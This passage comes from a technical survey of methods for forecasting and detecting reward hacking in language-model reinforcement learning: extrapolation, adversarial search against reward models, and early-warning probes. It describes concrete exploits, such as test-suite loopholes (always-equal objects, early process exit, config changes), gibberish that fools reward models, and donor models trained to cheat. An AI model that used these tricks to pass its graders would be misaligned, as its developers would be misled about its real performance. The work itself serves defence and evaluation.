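Even so, 37 of their 41 estimates were within a factor of three of the direct counts, some of which were only a few failures per 100,000 samples. The experiments covered short pieces of code from one model. They also found that the same α can produce very different amounts of change in different fine-tunes. For six fine-tunes of one model, the failure rates roughly lined up when plotted against KL divergence rather than α.

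Both methods can fail when a behaviour takes several forms. Suppose one form of an exploit starts at a rate of 1 in a million and becomes ten times as common with each step of amplification, while another stays at 1 in 10,000. After five steps, the first form makes up 10% of samples and far outnumbers the second. Extrapolating from there back to zero amplification gives an estimate of 1 in a million, which is about 100 times too low. On longer functions, Reichherzer and colleagues got one estimate about eight times too low and another five times too high. Reweighting the same amplified samples did worse when those samples lacked the target's failures. In one such case, the reweighted estimate was 1.3% of the true rate, while the extrapolated estimate was 31% too high.

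All of these experiments targeted an existing model, so the researchers could check the answer. To forecast a later policy, a tester would amplify past the planned end of training, find the exploit there and follow the line back to the planned end. The same formula applies, but nobody can count the target's failures until the run ends.

### Extrapolating weights

The other approach changes the model itself. With θ for the full set of weights,

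θ_new = θ_after + α·(θ_after − θ_before)

The result is an ordinary model that takes no more compute to run than the original. *Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) applied this formula to twelve public chat models, with α between 0.1 and 0.5, and improved all of them on two standard tests. In a controlled experiment, a model trained on 20% of the preference data and then extrapolated won 21.3% of comparisons against GPT-4, after a correction for answer length, compared with 17.3% for a model trained on all the data.

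The largest raw gain was 10.1 percentage points, for InternLM2 20B, but only 2.4 points remained after correcting for the GPT-4 judge's preference for longer answers. Zheng and colleagues note that extrapolation can amplify false cues learned in training, such as length. This amplification is useful for testing a grader because it makes a known weakness show up without further training.

More recent work tries to predict a particular later checkpoint. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, first posted January 2026) fitted a straight line to each weight over the course of a run. In the main experiment, the line explained more than 70% of the variation (an R² above 0.7) for 79% of the weights. The median R² stayed above 0.7 in all the RLVR settings tested, with models of up to 32 billion parameters, but was about 0.43 for ordinary supervised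 fine-tuning.

R² can make a path look more predictable than it is, since even a random walk with no trend has an average R² of roughly 0.4 against time. Forecasts are better evidence of predictability. Wang, Liu and colleagues drew a line through the weights at steps 0 and 300 and extended it. Accuracy on a mathematics competition kept rising until about step 900, then fell as the errors in the line grew. Alternating short stretches of real training with extrapolation let them go further. With 20 real steps for every 100 extrapolated ones, 180 real steps matched the accuracy of 1,100 steps of normal training.

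Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training*, introduced a method called RELEX that first removes some of the noise. For each block of weights, it collects the total change from the start at every observed step and finds the single direction v that accounts for most of this change. It then measures how far the weights have moved along v at each step, fits a line to those distances and extends it to a later step T:

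θ_T ≈ θ₀ + (a·T + b)·v

where a and b are the slope and intercept of the line. They trained three Qwen models on mathematics for 500 steps with GRPO and compared the results with predictions from the first part of the run. The table gives accuracy on the MATH test, in percent.

| Model | Start | Real step 500 | Step 500, predicted from 75 steps | Step 1,000, predicted from 75 steps | Step 500, predicted from 125 steps | Step 1,000, predicted from 125 steps |
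|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 48.2 | 71.5 | 71.6 | 68.4 | 70.9 | 71.6 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 64.0 | 85.5 | 85.6 | 73.6 | 83.7 | 50.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 73.9 | 88.5 | 87.0 | 50.4 | 87.5 | 85.6 |

At step 500 the predictions are very good for ones that use 15% or 25% of the run. By step 1,000 some of them are worse than the untrained model. Observing more steps fixed the extrapolated 8B model but made the extrapolated 4B model much worse, so a tester without the real run would not know which prediction to trust. When Wei and colleagues extrapolated logits instead, accuracy was lower, between 64.9% and 81.8% for the three models.

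### Equal scores from different models

A predicted model that matches the real model's accuracy is useful for saving on training, but for testing a grader, it must also make the same kinds of mistakes as the real model.

Wei and colleagues compared the 1.5B model's real weights with those predicted from 75 steps. They measured direction with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two changes point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. It was 0.72 at step 100 but only 0.35 at step 500, when the predicted change was 2.7 times as large as the real one. These figures are averages over blocks of weights. If they described a single change, the prediction would contain about 95% of the real movement, plus about 2.5 times as much movement in unrelated directions. The predicted checkpoint would then be further from the real one than the starting model was, even though the two score 71.6% and 71.5%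 on MATH.

Extra movement in the weights may not matter much if it has little effect on the text. But it could change the text's style, length or honesty. A mathematics test doesn't measure these changes, and a reward model might well reward them.

Wang, Liu and colleagues found that a model produced by extrapolating logits outperformed normally trained checkpoints, averaging 0.467 across four tests compared with 0.448. They suggest that extrapolation continues the steady improvement from early training and avoids damage that can occur late in a run. Someone testing a grader is looking for that damage, so an extrapolated model that avoids it would make the grader look safer than it is.

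### When later training changes direction

The evidence for straight lines comes mainly from answers that were common from the start. Wang, Liu and colleagues measured how token probabilities changed in a fixed set of solutions written by the starting model. The probabilities of those solutions may change steadily even while the policy is learning to write something outside that set.

Their theory has the same limitation. They prove that if rewards are right-or-wrong and the model stays close to where it started, the GRPO update stays near one fixed direction, which is the average push towards the starting policy's successful answers. In the three-answer example, the exploit makes up about 0.014% of the high-scoring answers at the start, so it would have almost no influence on that direction.

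The earlier three-answer example made extrapolation look easier than it is, because it assumed that training had already reached the tilted policy at β = 1. Policy gradient initially raises the good answer's logit more than 600 times as fast as the exploit's. Extrapolating from that early change would make the exploit rarer relative to the good answer, and the grader would pass the test.

Chance makes this worse, because training can reward an exploit only after sampling it. If a run samples 2,000 answers per step and each answer has a one-in-a-million chance of being the exploit, the first 75 steps have about a 14% chance of producing it at least once, and the full 500 steps have about a 63% chance. So in roughly half of such runs, the policy first finds the exploit after the 75 observed steps. Similar answers might have earned some reward and left a trace in those steps, but this isn't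 guaranteed.

*Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) reports increases of this size in how often a policy broke the rules of its task. In nine test cases, the starting model committed no violations in 36 attempts, and after reinforcement learning the policy committed them in 32 of 36. The behaviour may have been rare at the start rather than absent, since each case had only four attempts and zero in 36 is compatible with an average rate of up to about 8%. In another group of cases, violations rose from 1 in 48 to 48 in 48, so the starting model already showed some of the behaviour, which training could have amplified. These before-and-after counts don't show how early in training the change became detectable.

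Developers can also change the direction themselves. If they train on mathematics for the first third of a run and then switch to coding, the early change is little help in predicting how the policy will exploit the coding tests. Wang, Liu and colleagues expect the weights to move in a separate straight line during each stage, but have not tested this. They also leave open whether training on a learned reward model is as linear as training on programmatic checks, which is a large gap for anyone testing a reward model. They found that weights stop moving in straight lines near *entropy collapse*, the point where a policy's answers lose most of their variety.

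*What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) compared which problems independent runs from the same starting model learned to solve. The median correlation in these gains between checkpoints from different families of runs was 0.50 for one starting model and 0.33 for another. An existing checkpoint still predicted a new run better than any measurement of the starting model alone. If a developer has a finished run from the same starting model, sampling from it may therefore give a better preview of the policy a new run will produce than extrapolation does, although this evidence is about improvements and not exploits.

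Extrapolating too far also produces text that no trained policy would write. In one example from Liu, Guo and colleagues, a seven-billion-parameter model began to run words together at α = 9. A reward model might score such text almost arbitrarily, so a high score for nonsense could be a false alarm. The average proxy reward can help detect this problem. Reinforcement learning normally raises it, so if it falls as α increases, the extrapolated model probably no longer resembles a policy that training would produce.

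### How to test a grader this way

Most of these studies examined only the policy. Zheng and colleagues came closest to testing a grader when they scored extrapolated answers with a reward model to choose the best α. They picked a reward model that had played no part in training, to reduce the risk of reward hacking. A tester would instead score the answers with the reward model used in training, to see what it gets wrong. No study seems to have compared a reward model's errors on extrapolated answers with its errors on answers from the real later checkpoint.

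Such a comparison would be fairly cheap for a developer with saved checkpoints from finished runs:

1. Take a run in which the grader stayed the same throughout. Choose an early checkpoint, for example at 10% of the run, and keep the final one aside.
2. Fix α before looking at the final checkpoint. If change continues in a straight line, a checkpoint at a fraction f of the run needs α = (1 − f)/f, which is 9 at 10% and 4 at 20%. Try a few smaller values as well, since straight-line forecasts tend to overshoot.
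3. Give the same few hundred prompts to the early checkpoint, the extrapolated models and the final checkpoint. Add best-of-n answers from the early checkpoint, to find out whether extrapolation is any better than the simpler preview.
4. Score every answer with the grader, and have people judge the answers without knowing which model wrote them.
5. Compare the grader's average error and pairwise accuracy on each set. Then sort the answers it overrated by the type of fault.

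The last step matters because the averages can match by accident. Suppose the grader overrates 20% of the extrapolated model's answers and 18% of the final policy's. If the overrated answers were mostly repetitive in the first group and mostly flattering in the second, the forecast was wrong despite the similar rates. A developer who corrected the grader's overrating of repetitive answers would still get a flattering policy.

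The developer should test the method on several graders, including some that later failed and some that did not, with more than one random seed for each. The method should rank the graders by their eventual errors more accurately than fresh samples from the early checkpoint do. The developer should also count the faults that appear only in the extrapolated answers, since each false alarm takes up time and may lead to a needless change to the grader.

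## Searching for answers a reward model wrongly scores highly

Extrapolation amplifies changes that training has already begun to make, so it can miss an exploit that the policy has not yet tried. A more direct approach is to search for bad answers that the grader scores highly. This is a form of *red-teaming*, the practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses.

People who red-team a policy usually search for prompts that make it misbehave and rely on a trusted grader to recognise the misbehaviour. When the target is a reward model, the grader itself may be wrong. The tester usually keeps the prompt fixed and searches for answers with a high proxy reward and a low gold reward, whether or not the current policy would write them. The search simulates a later policy that has learned to exploit the grader.

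Searching is attractive when exploits are rare, because the tester doesn't have to draw answers from the starting policy. But finding an exploit doesn't show how often a policy would produce it, and the tester still needs a way to recognise that the answer is worthless.

### An adversary with two reward models

The simplest search is to train a policy against the reward model for far too long and read its answers. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, tried this as a baseline, training for three times as many steps as produced the best policy. It worked poorly, and in their simulated setting the overtrained policy often gave good answers with minor quirks, such as too much formatting.

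Their own method, Adv-RM, trains an adversary using two reward models. Let R₁ be the score from the target and R₂ the score from a second reward model, both rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. T(x) is the average score that the target gives the starting policy's answers to prompt x. The adversary's reward for an answer y is

R₁(x,y) − λ·R₂(x,y) if R₁(x,y) > T(x)

R₁(x,y) − C otherwise

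The constant C is large enough that the second line always gives a lower reward than the first. The adversary therefore has to write answers that the target scores above average, and among those, its reward is highest for the answers that the second model scores lowest.

Bukharin and colleagues set λ between 8 and 12, because two reward models can both give an answer a high score but differ on how high. Suppose one answer scores +5 on the target and +2 on the second model, while another scores +1 and −2. With λ = 1, both answers get a reward of 3. With λ = 10, the first answer gets −15 and the second answer, which is much more likely to be bad, gets 21.

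They checked these choices in a simulation where a 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold reward. An attack succeeded if the answer scored above average on the target but about two standard deviations below average on the gold reward. The full method succeeded 93% of the time, compared with 16% when the two models had equal weights and 0% without a threshold.

However, the threshold is low for a test of later policies. An answer passes if its score from the target beats the starting policy's average, and a large λ gives the adversary little incentive to raise that score further. As ordinary training raises the policy's average reward, an answer that barely passed will fall below the average, and policy gradient will make it rarer. To find the errors a later policy would exploit, testers should probably sort the results by the target's score instead of by the disagreement.

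### Disagreement in place of human labels

Adv-RM doesn't need people to judge the adversary's answers. It assumes an answer is bad if the target scores it above the threshold and the gap between the two models' scores is more than 1.96 standard deviations above the average gap for the starting policy's answers. To repair the target, the researchers pair each of these bad answers with an above-average answer from the starting policy, which they label as better. They add about 1,000 of these pairs to the original comparisons, retrain the reward model from scratch and attack it again. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked.

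The assumption holds reasonably well for large disagreements. In the simulation, disagreement correlated with the gold reward at −0.70 on the adversary's answers, but at only −0.05 on the starting policy's answers. Small disagreements are therefore mostly noise. Bukharin and colleagues conclude that penalising disagreement throughout training, as some earlier methods do, is not ideal.

If the second model is the one making the mistake, the method gives a good answer a bad label, and retraining copies the mistake into the target. The method also misses errors that both models share, such as a learned preference for apologies, because the models don't disagree about them. An apology raises both scores, but the rise in R₂ lowers the adversary's reward ten times as much as the rise in R₁ increases it, so the search moves away from the shared error. The two reward models in the simulation were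 trained on the same data and differed only in the random seed that set its order, so comparing them can reveal errors that vary with the seed but is unlikely to reveal errors that come from the data.

A second reward model trained on different data can help find these answers. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) tested a reward model that had learned to favor answers containing the word "AI". Given two answers with similar content, it scored the one containing "AI" higher in 76.9% of cases. Four outside reward models more often gave the higher score to the answer without it. Comparing scores with any of those four could have exposed the bias, but comparing with a copy trained on the same data probably would not have.

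Outside models also share weaknesses. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) measured five strong reward models and found that problems with length, sycophancy and overconfidence persist despite earlier work on fixing them. A search based on disagreement between models is likely to miss a bias they share. It would also have missed the misleading text described earlier, because both the small reasoning judge and its gold judge gave that text high scores.

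### Attack results and the effect of repair

Bukharin and colleagues attacked three reward models that ranked near the top of RewardBench. Four annotators judged 50 pairs of answers per method without knowing which method had produced which answers. The table gives the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the answer the reward model had scored lower.

| Reward model under attack | Adv-RM, human judges | Adv-RM, DeepSeek-R1 as judge | Adv-RM, Llama 405B as judge | Overtrained policy, human judges |
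|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 99% | 99% | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% | 71% | 24% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% | 76% | 82% | 18% |

Each reward model had a different weakness. One overrated answers that only repeated the question, another long answers containing nonsense, and the third text without punctuation. Attacks on one Nemotron model did not work on the other. In the second row, a tester relying on Llama 405B would have thought the reward model far more robust than people found it to be. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that adversarial answers fool judge models too.

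Human judges did not confirm about a fifth of the attacks on the two Nemotron models, because they either saw no clear difference between the paired answers or preferred the adversary's. Using all the pairs for retraining without a human check would add a fair number of useless or wrong labels.

The repair experiments used smaller reward models, with eight billion parameters, and measured the policies trained on them. With a repaired reward model, the policy stayed better than its starting point for two to three times as many steps as with an ordinary one, according to two judge models and a larger reward model. In the simulation, the policy's highest gold reward was only slightly higher than with an ordinary reward model, so the main benefit was a slower decline afterwards. The repair raised the reward model's RewardBench score only from 83.3 to 84.0, which would have been almost no reason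 to prefer the repaired version.

Ordinary training took 224 A100 GPU hours, including the reward model, and two rounds of Adv-RM raised the total to 672. Training one adversary takes 192 hours, the same as training the policy. With the compute for one search, a developer could therefore run the planned training with the unrepaired grader and have people read the results. The search is worth running only if it finds something that such a trial run would miss, or finds it more reliably.

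### When the policy and the reward model fail together

Adv-RM repairs the reward model but does not examine what the current policy does wrong. *ARES* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) searches for harmful requests on which both the policy and the reward model fail. A helper model writes a harmful request disguised as a legitimate one, along with a harmful answer and a safe answer. The policy then answers the request, a judge model rates that answer for harm, and the reward model scores the answers. Later requests are more likely to use themes and disguises that have worked before.

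| What fails | Policy's own answer | Reward model | What ARES repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | Safe | Scores the helper's harmful answer highly | Reward model |
| Policy only | Harmful | Scores it low | Policy |
| Both | Harmful | Scores it highly | Both |

If only the policy fails, further training should help, because the reward model already penalises the behaviour. If both fail, training will reinforce something the policy already does. If only the reward model fails, the current policy does not write the wrongly rewarded answers, but further training may lead it to do so.

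ARES repairs the reward model first, because the policy's next round of training depends on that model's scores. It mixes the new examples with general helpfulness data and with harmless requests that look harmful, so that the policy does not learn to refuse everything.

The policy was a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters, and the reward model had 4 billion. After ARES, the policy answered safely on 95% of HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, up from 75%. The same repair procedure with a general safety dataset reached 88%. Wrong refusals of harmless requests rose from 7% to 10%. On RewardBench, the reward model's average on the safety questions rose from 93.2% to 97.6%, but its score on harmless requests that look harmful fell from 95.2% to 93.4%.

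Repairing the reward model seems to matter. A policy trained on 3,000 ARES prompts with the original reward model reached 86% on HarmBench, while one trained with both repairs and only 2,000 examples reached 91%.

In the first search, 63.5% of attempts exposed a weakness, compared with 4.3% in a second search of the repaired system. This is strong evidence that the repair worked against this kind of attack, but the second search used similar themes and disguises to the first. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) found that training a model against one kind of attack often fails to protect it against others. Training against several kinds together worked better, and policies trained on the resulting reward models showed less reward hacking.

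The whole ARES procedure took about 13 hours on eight A100s, or 104 GPU hours. Its search depends on a judge model, but three human annotators who checked 100 examples agreed with all of the judge's "safe" labels and 96% of its "unsafe" ones. A larger limitation is that the policy trained for only 1.5 hours after the repair, so it is still unknown whether a long run would expose new errors in the repaired reward model.

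### Searches that don't rely on disagreement

A tester can avoid the problem of shared errors by labeling each answer good or bad according to which policy wrote it, as Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) do in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*. They train one policy on human preferences and another on the same preferences reversed, so that the second tends to write bad answers. As the second policy writes, the reward model scores its likely next words, and the method picks words that raise the score while keeping the text fluent. The result should be a bad answer with a high score. The first policy, steered the opposite way, produces good answers with low scores.

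The repair added only about 10% more training pairs and made the reward model more robust on average to padding, repetition and misspelling, though slightly less robust to changes in capitalisation. Accuracy on ordinary pairs fell a little, from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other. The search clearly beat simpler methods at finding good answers with low scores, but not at finding bad answers with high scores. This limits its usefulness here, because training pushes a policy toward overrated answers.

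Another approach leaves the reward model as it is and adds a detector. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trains a "Hacker" to get high scores while evading an "Auditor", a classifier that reads the reward model's internal activations. A KL penalty keeps the Hacker close to the starting policy, which makes its exploits more like those that real training would produce. The reward model gave 500 genuine answers an average score of 0.91 and 500 exploits an average of 0.89. The Auditor's estimated probability that an answer was genuine averaged 0.89 for the genuine answers and 0.21 for the exploits.

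During ordinary training, the frozen Auditor then reduces the reward for suspicious answers. Beigi and colleagues compared this with retraining the reward model, measuring how often the trained policy gave up correct answers when the user disagreed. For Llama 3.1 8B, the rates were:

| Training method | Sycophancy |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% |
| Original reward model | 67.6% |
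| Reward model repaired with Adv-RM | 47.6% |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's answers | 43.1% |
| Original reward model with the Auditor | 36.4% |

Beigi and colleagues attribute Adv-RM's weaker result to biases that both of its reward models learned from the same data. This fits the argument above, although the comparison doesn't isolate that cause. Their method's lead over Adv-RM was even larger for programs that game their tests.

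A search can also produce a description of a weakness instead of a set of bad answers. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) have a language model suggest possible biases in plain words and refine them over several rounds, which worked better than picking the best from one large batch. They found that Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model, tends to favour redundant spacing and made-up content. In *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI use reinforcement learning to turn a reward model into a readable list of criteria, which people can check for criteria they never intended.

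A plausible description of a bias may still be wrong. *RewardExplainer* (2026) keeps a suggested bias only if the reward model disagreed with a human preference on the pair in question, and if editing the answers to add or remove the feature changes the scores as predicted. Because the first check uses human labels, it can catch a bias that every available reward model shares. Once a bias has been described, it may be easy to repair. Fein and colleagues reduced the simpler biases by adjusting the reward model internally, using very little labelled data.

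### Would training find the same errors?

An adversary can find very large errors in a reward model that no ordinary policy would reach. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) attacked the reward model that ranked first on RewardBench 2, using a searcher that was not confined to normal language. Its gibberish scored 43.8 on average, compared with 17.5 for GPT-5's answers, and all 800 samples scored higher than GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. Random gibberish averaged −3.4 and never scored higher than GPT-5's answer.

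A policy that starts from fluent text has almost no chance of writing any particular answer of this kind, though the error is real. If each of 2,048 tokens had a probability of one in a thousand, the answer's log-probability would be about −14,000. Tilting the policy at β = 1 would add only the 26-point difference in score. There may be many such answers, which would make it more likely that the policy writes one of them, but a developer who trains with a KL penalty can reasonably give this error a low priority.

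Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, compared judges' known errors with real training runs. They measured how often each of seven language-model judges of mathematics answers accepted 14 types of non-answer, such as a bare claim to be correct. They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with the judge's verdict as its only reward.

The starting policy almost never gave such answers on its own. They made up 19 of 174,760 samples, so even a judge that accepted every one would have rewarded only about 0.03 of them per training step. In the main runs, no type of answer became common from a starting rate below 1.92 rewarded answers per step. Control runs with the most vulnerable judge showed no exploitation in 300 steps. A search would have found alarming errors in these judges that the policy did not learn to exploit in training of this scale and length.

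To study exploitation, the researchers first had to teach the policy to give each type of non-answer between 0.3% and 4% of the time. The policy then exploited the judge in 12 of the main runs. The type that the judge accepted most often was the first to increase sharply in only 6 of them. In all 12, the first type to increase was the one with the highest product of acceptance rate and frequency in the starting policy.

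A refined version of this product subtracts the judge's average acceptance rate and divides by the standard deviation of the reward. Apart from the division, it is the earlier covariance forecast applied to the type of answer. It was slightly better than the original product at separating the types that spread from those that didn't. So a list of errors from a search is much more useful once the tester has estimated how often the current policy gives each type of answer.

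But an error that the policy rarely exploits at the start can still become a problem later in the run. In six of Lyu and colleagues' runs, a second type of exploit spread after the first, and each time the judge accepted it more often than the first. Once the policy gives the first exploit most of the time, only an answer with a higher acceptance rate can grow relative to it. The severity of the grader's errors therefore matters more in long runs, and a search is good at finding severe errors.

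Adversarial search can also miss reward model errors that a policy learns to exploit during training. Adv-RM's answers are not very diverse, and Bukharin and colleagues suggest this is why adding more than about 1,000 of them made the final policy worse. The search also favours answers that a second reward model scores very low, but overoptimised policies often write fluent, mostly good answers with features that raise the score without improving the answer, such as needless formatting. The second model may well score those answers highly too, so the search can miss them.

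Training can run longer after Adv-RM's repairs, which is the best evidence that the errors it finds matter in practice. But some of the benefit may come from showing the reward model a wider range of bad answers, whether or not a policy would ever have exploited them. A much simpler method, which adds randomly chosen answers to other prompts as examples of bad answers, was also a strong defence in the same experiments, though less stable.

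A comparison with real training could settle this. Before the run, the tester would search with a fixed budget, have people confirm the errors and sort them into a list of types, and estimate how often the starting policy makes each type of error. The tester would then train several policies to the end with the unrepaired grader. People who had not seen the list would sort the bad answers that scored highly by type. If the policies exploited many types that were not on the list, the search would be missing errors that matter. If many types on the list never appeared, repairing them would be wasted work, which is a less serious problem.

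A second set of runs would test the repair by retraining one grader on the adversary's answers, another on the same number of random bad answers, and a third on bad answers from an overtrained policy. If the first grader held up no longer than the others, the extra effort of using an adversary would be hard to justify. Lyu and colleagues have done part of the first experiment, but they artificially raised the starting rates and used a fixed list of 14 exploit types, so they could not count exploits missing from the list. Bukharin and colleagues have done part of the second, but did not check whether policies trained on the unrepaired reward model exploited the errors their adversary had found.

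## Predicting when a policy will start to exploit its grader

A developer who finds a fault in a grader may not have to fix it before training. If the policy would take 2,000 steps to start exploiting the fault and the planned run has 500, the run will probably end first. Watching the policy's answers for the exploit gives little warning. Suppose an exploit starts in one answer in 10,000 and has a constant advantage in reward. Under the growth equation in Reflection AI's report, 99% of the time it takes to reach half of all answers will pass while it is still in fewer than 1% of them.

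### Onset and what to forecast

*Onset* is the point in training at which an exploit becomes common, but researchers use different thresholds for it. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, set onset at the first step where at least half of the sampled answers exploit the grader. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, require a rate of at least 25% at two evaluations in a row. Their policies met that threshold near step 164 but were still at about 40% near step 180, so the SimHack definition would give a later onset for the same training. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, asked only whether an exploit's rate would pass 10% at any time before training ended.

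A forecast can be about which exploit will appear, when it will become common, or how common it will be. An exploit that spreads early may still never reach half of all answers, for example because it works on only a tenth of the prompts. Someone repairing the grader mostly wants to know which exploit to expect, while someone planning the length of a run wants to know when it will become common.

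All three groups used graders with known faults and measured how the policy responded. Their results therefore describe the policy's behaviour and don't show whether a grader has other faults.

### Starting the policy's reasoning with a cheater's words

EleutherAI's method, *reasoning interpolation*, estimates how often a policy would use an exploit that is still too rare to appear in ordinary samples. It applies to models that write out their reasoning before answering, and it assumes that these models usually reason about an exploit before using it.

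EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* uses 1,200 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit. Each kind has its own faulty checker that accepts that exploit and none of the others, and a secure checker tests whether the solution works. The exploits range from inserting a particular string as a comment to changing the test inputs to ones with known answers. Every problem includes a hint that makes it possible to work out the exploit.

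The method has four steps:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the policy on problems followed directly by exploiting solutions, with no reasoning in between. This copy is the *donor model*.
2. Let the donor solve problems with reasoning. About 34% of its answers still exploited the checker, and the reasoning generally showed that it meant to.
3. Give the policy the first few words of the donor's reasoning as the start of its own, and let it continue.
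4. Count the exploits, weighting each one by how likely the policy was to start that way, compared with the donor.

For one problem with m attempts, the estimated exploit rate is

(1/m) Σ Eᵢ · p(yᵢ)/q(yᵢ)

where Eᵢ is 1 if attempt i exploits the checker and 0 otherwise, yᵢ is the borrowed opening (the *prefix*), and p and q are its probabilities under the policy and the donor. The ratio is an importance weight like those described earlier, except that here the samples come from a model built to cheat.

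A good prefix leads to exploits often and is also something the policy might plausibly write. The donor's training never touched its reasoning, so its reasoning should still read like the policy's. Measurements at the first checkpoint, with five-word prefixes, support this:

| Source of the prefix | Average log-probability under the policy | Attempts that exploited the checker |
|---|---|---|
| Donor made from the same model | −15.8 | 4.1% |
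| Donor from another model family | −44.5 | 3.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, asked to write exploit reasoning | −28.8 | 0.5% |

With 100 words from the related donor, the exploit rate rose to 18.6%, but the log-probability fell to −145.9. Longer prefixes produce more exploits, but each exploit counts for far less in the estimate.

The policy was OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b, which EleutherAI fine-tuned on a separate set of exploits. To check the estimates, the researchers also sampled each checkpoint without a prefix, with 64 attempts per problem at the early checkpoints.

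| Checkpoint | Estimated exploit rate | Measured exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000003% | 0.03% |
| 6 | 0.005% | 0.3% |
| 15 | 0.000005% | 0.45% |
| 25 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| 44 | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| 76 | 140% | 35% |
| 228 | 110% | 61% |

At the first three checkpoints, the estimates were too low by roughly two to five orders of magnitude. The first was three exploits in a billion answers, when the true rate was already about three in 10,000. The estimates were also noisy, because each was based on one to ten successful exploits. Between checkpoints 6 and 15, the estimate fell a thousandfold while the true rate rose.

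The trend in the estimates was more useful than their level. EleutherAI fitted a line to the estimates for each exploit type over the first few checkpoints and used the slope to predict whether that type would pass 10%. Of the 16 cases, 6 passed 10%. EleutherAI scored the predictions by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen case that passed had a steeper slope than a randomly chosen one that didn't, which is 0.5 for guessing. The AUC was 0.90 with two checkpoints and 1.00, a perfect separation, with three. Prefixes from the unrelated donor gave 0.82 with three checkpoints, and Claude's gave 0.52.

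### Why it missed the early exploits

The estimates were low because the donor's prefixes did not cover the reasoning that led to most early exploits. EleutherAI searched the reasoning behind real exploits for words such as "cheat" and "bypass". At checkpoint 15, 62.5% of the exploits had no such word in their reasoning, compared with only 16.7% at checkpoint 44. Early in training, the policy mostly reasoned in an ordinary way and happened to write code that exploited the checker. The donor's prefixes start with talk of exploiting, so they leave out this ordinary reasoning, and the weights cannot correct for samples that are missing.

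Four of the more complicated exploit types first appeared in ordinary samples at checkpoint 25, when their estimated rate was 0.08% and their measured rate was 0.10%. This close match is encouraging, since complicated exploits probably do need deliberate reasoning. But at checkpoint 44, the estimate for the same four types was about five times too low.

The perfect AUC is weaker evidence than it looks, because the controls made the task easy. Only two of the ten negative cases came from the policy trained on exploits, and the other eight came from controls trained on unrelated data. Suppose we ignored the estimates and predicted that the exploit-trained policy would always exploit and the controls never would. That rule would have an AUC of 0.90, counting ties as half, so the method's advantage over it comes from those two cases. EleutherAI had already found that similar fine-tuning made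 GPT-OSS models more likely to use types of exploit they hadn't been trained on, so the rule would have been an obvious one to try.

Supervised fine-tuning also made forecasting easier, because the developer supplies the exploits and each pass through the data pushes the policy further towards them. In reinforcement learning the policy has to find exploits itself, so the exploit rate may hardly move for a long time and then climb quickly. EleutherAI chose supervised training partly because its learning curve is more predictable and partly because of technical trouble with reinforcement learning. EleutherAI describes its results as promising but inconclusive.

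### Asking the policy about known exploits

Beigi and colleagues, who also built the Auditor described earlier, looked for signs that a policy has learned a loophole before the policy uses it often. They trained seven open-weight models with reinforcement learning on programming problems, including four sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 7B. The proxy reward was the share of an incomplete test suite that a program passed, and the gold reward came from the complete suite. The incomplete suite had three loopholes. A program could return an object that counts as equal to anything, make the test process exit early, or add a configuration file that changes how the tests run. They counted a solution as a hack if it scored at least 0.8 on the proxy and below 0.1 on the gold reward.

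They call the ability they measured PRIME, after the title of the paper. It has three components:

- *Correctness self-assessment* is telling whether a solution really solves the task.
- *Proxy recognition* is predicting whether the tests will accept the solution.
- *Exploit reasoning* is identifying how a wrong solution can get past the tests.

At every checkpoint, the researchers showed the policy the same problems with the same finished solutions, some of them hacks, and asked one question about each of the three components. The policy saw no test results and none of the reasoning that had produced the solutions. Two judge models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the replies from 0 to 5. The PRIME score is the share of hacks on which the policy scores at least 4 on all three components. Since the questions never change, a rising score must reflect changes in the policy. Reading the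 policy's own reasoning during training would have missed about a third of the exploit knowledge in its replies.

The components rose one after another, passing 0.25 at about steps 27, 47 and 103. The PRIME score passed 0.35 near step 124, about 40 steps before the onset of hacking near step 164. The order was the same for thresholds near 0.35, but the length of the lead depends on the thresholds chosen for the score and for onset. Gold reward peaked near step 100, so a developer able to run the complete test suite could have noticed a problem at about the same time without asking the policy anything.

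A better test of the score is whether it improves on predictions made from the current hack rate alone. Beigi and colleagues took 200 checkpoints from before onset, grouped them by hack rate and PRIME score, and looked at the hack rate 20 steps later.

| Hack rate now | Later rate, low PRIME score | Later rate, middle score | Later rate, high score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 5% | 18% | 37% |
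| 5–15% | 12% | 31% | 56% |
| 15–30% | 25% | 48% | 63% |

A policy that rarely hacks but has a high score goes on to hack more than one that already hacks 15–30% of the time but has a low score. Timing may explain some of this, because among checkpoints with the same hack rate, those with high scores are probably later in training and so closer to onset. Comparing checkpoints at the same step of different runs would show how much the score itself adds to the prediction.

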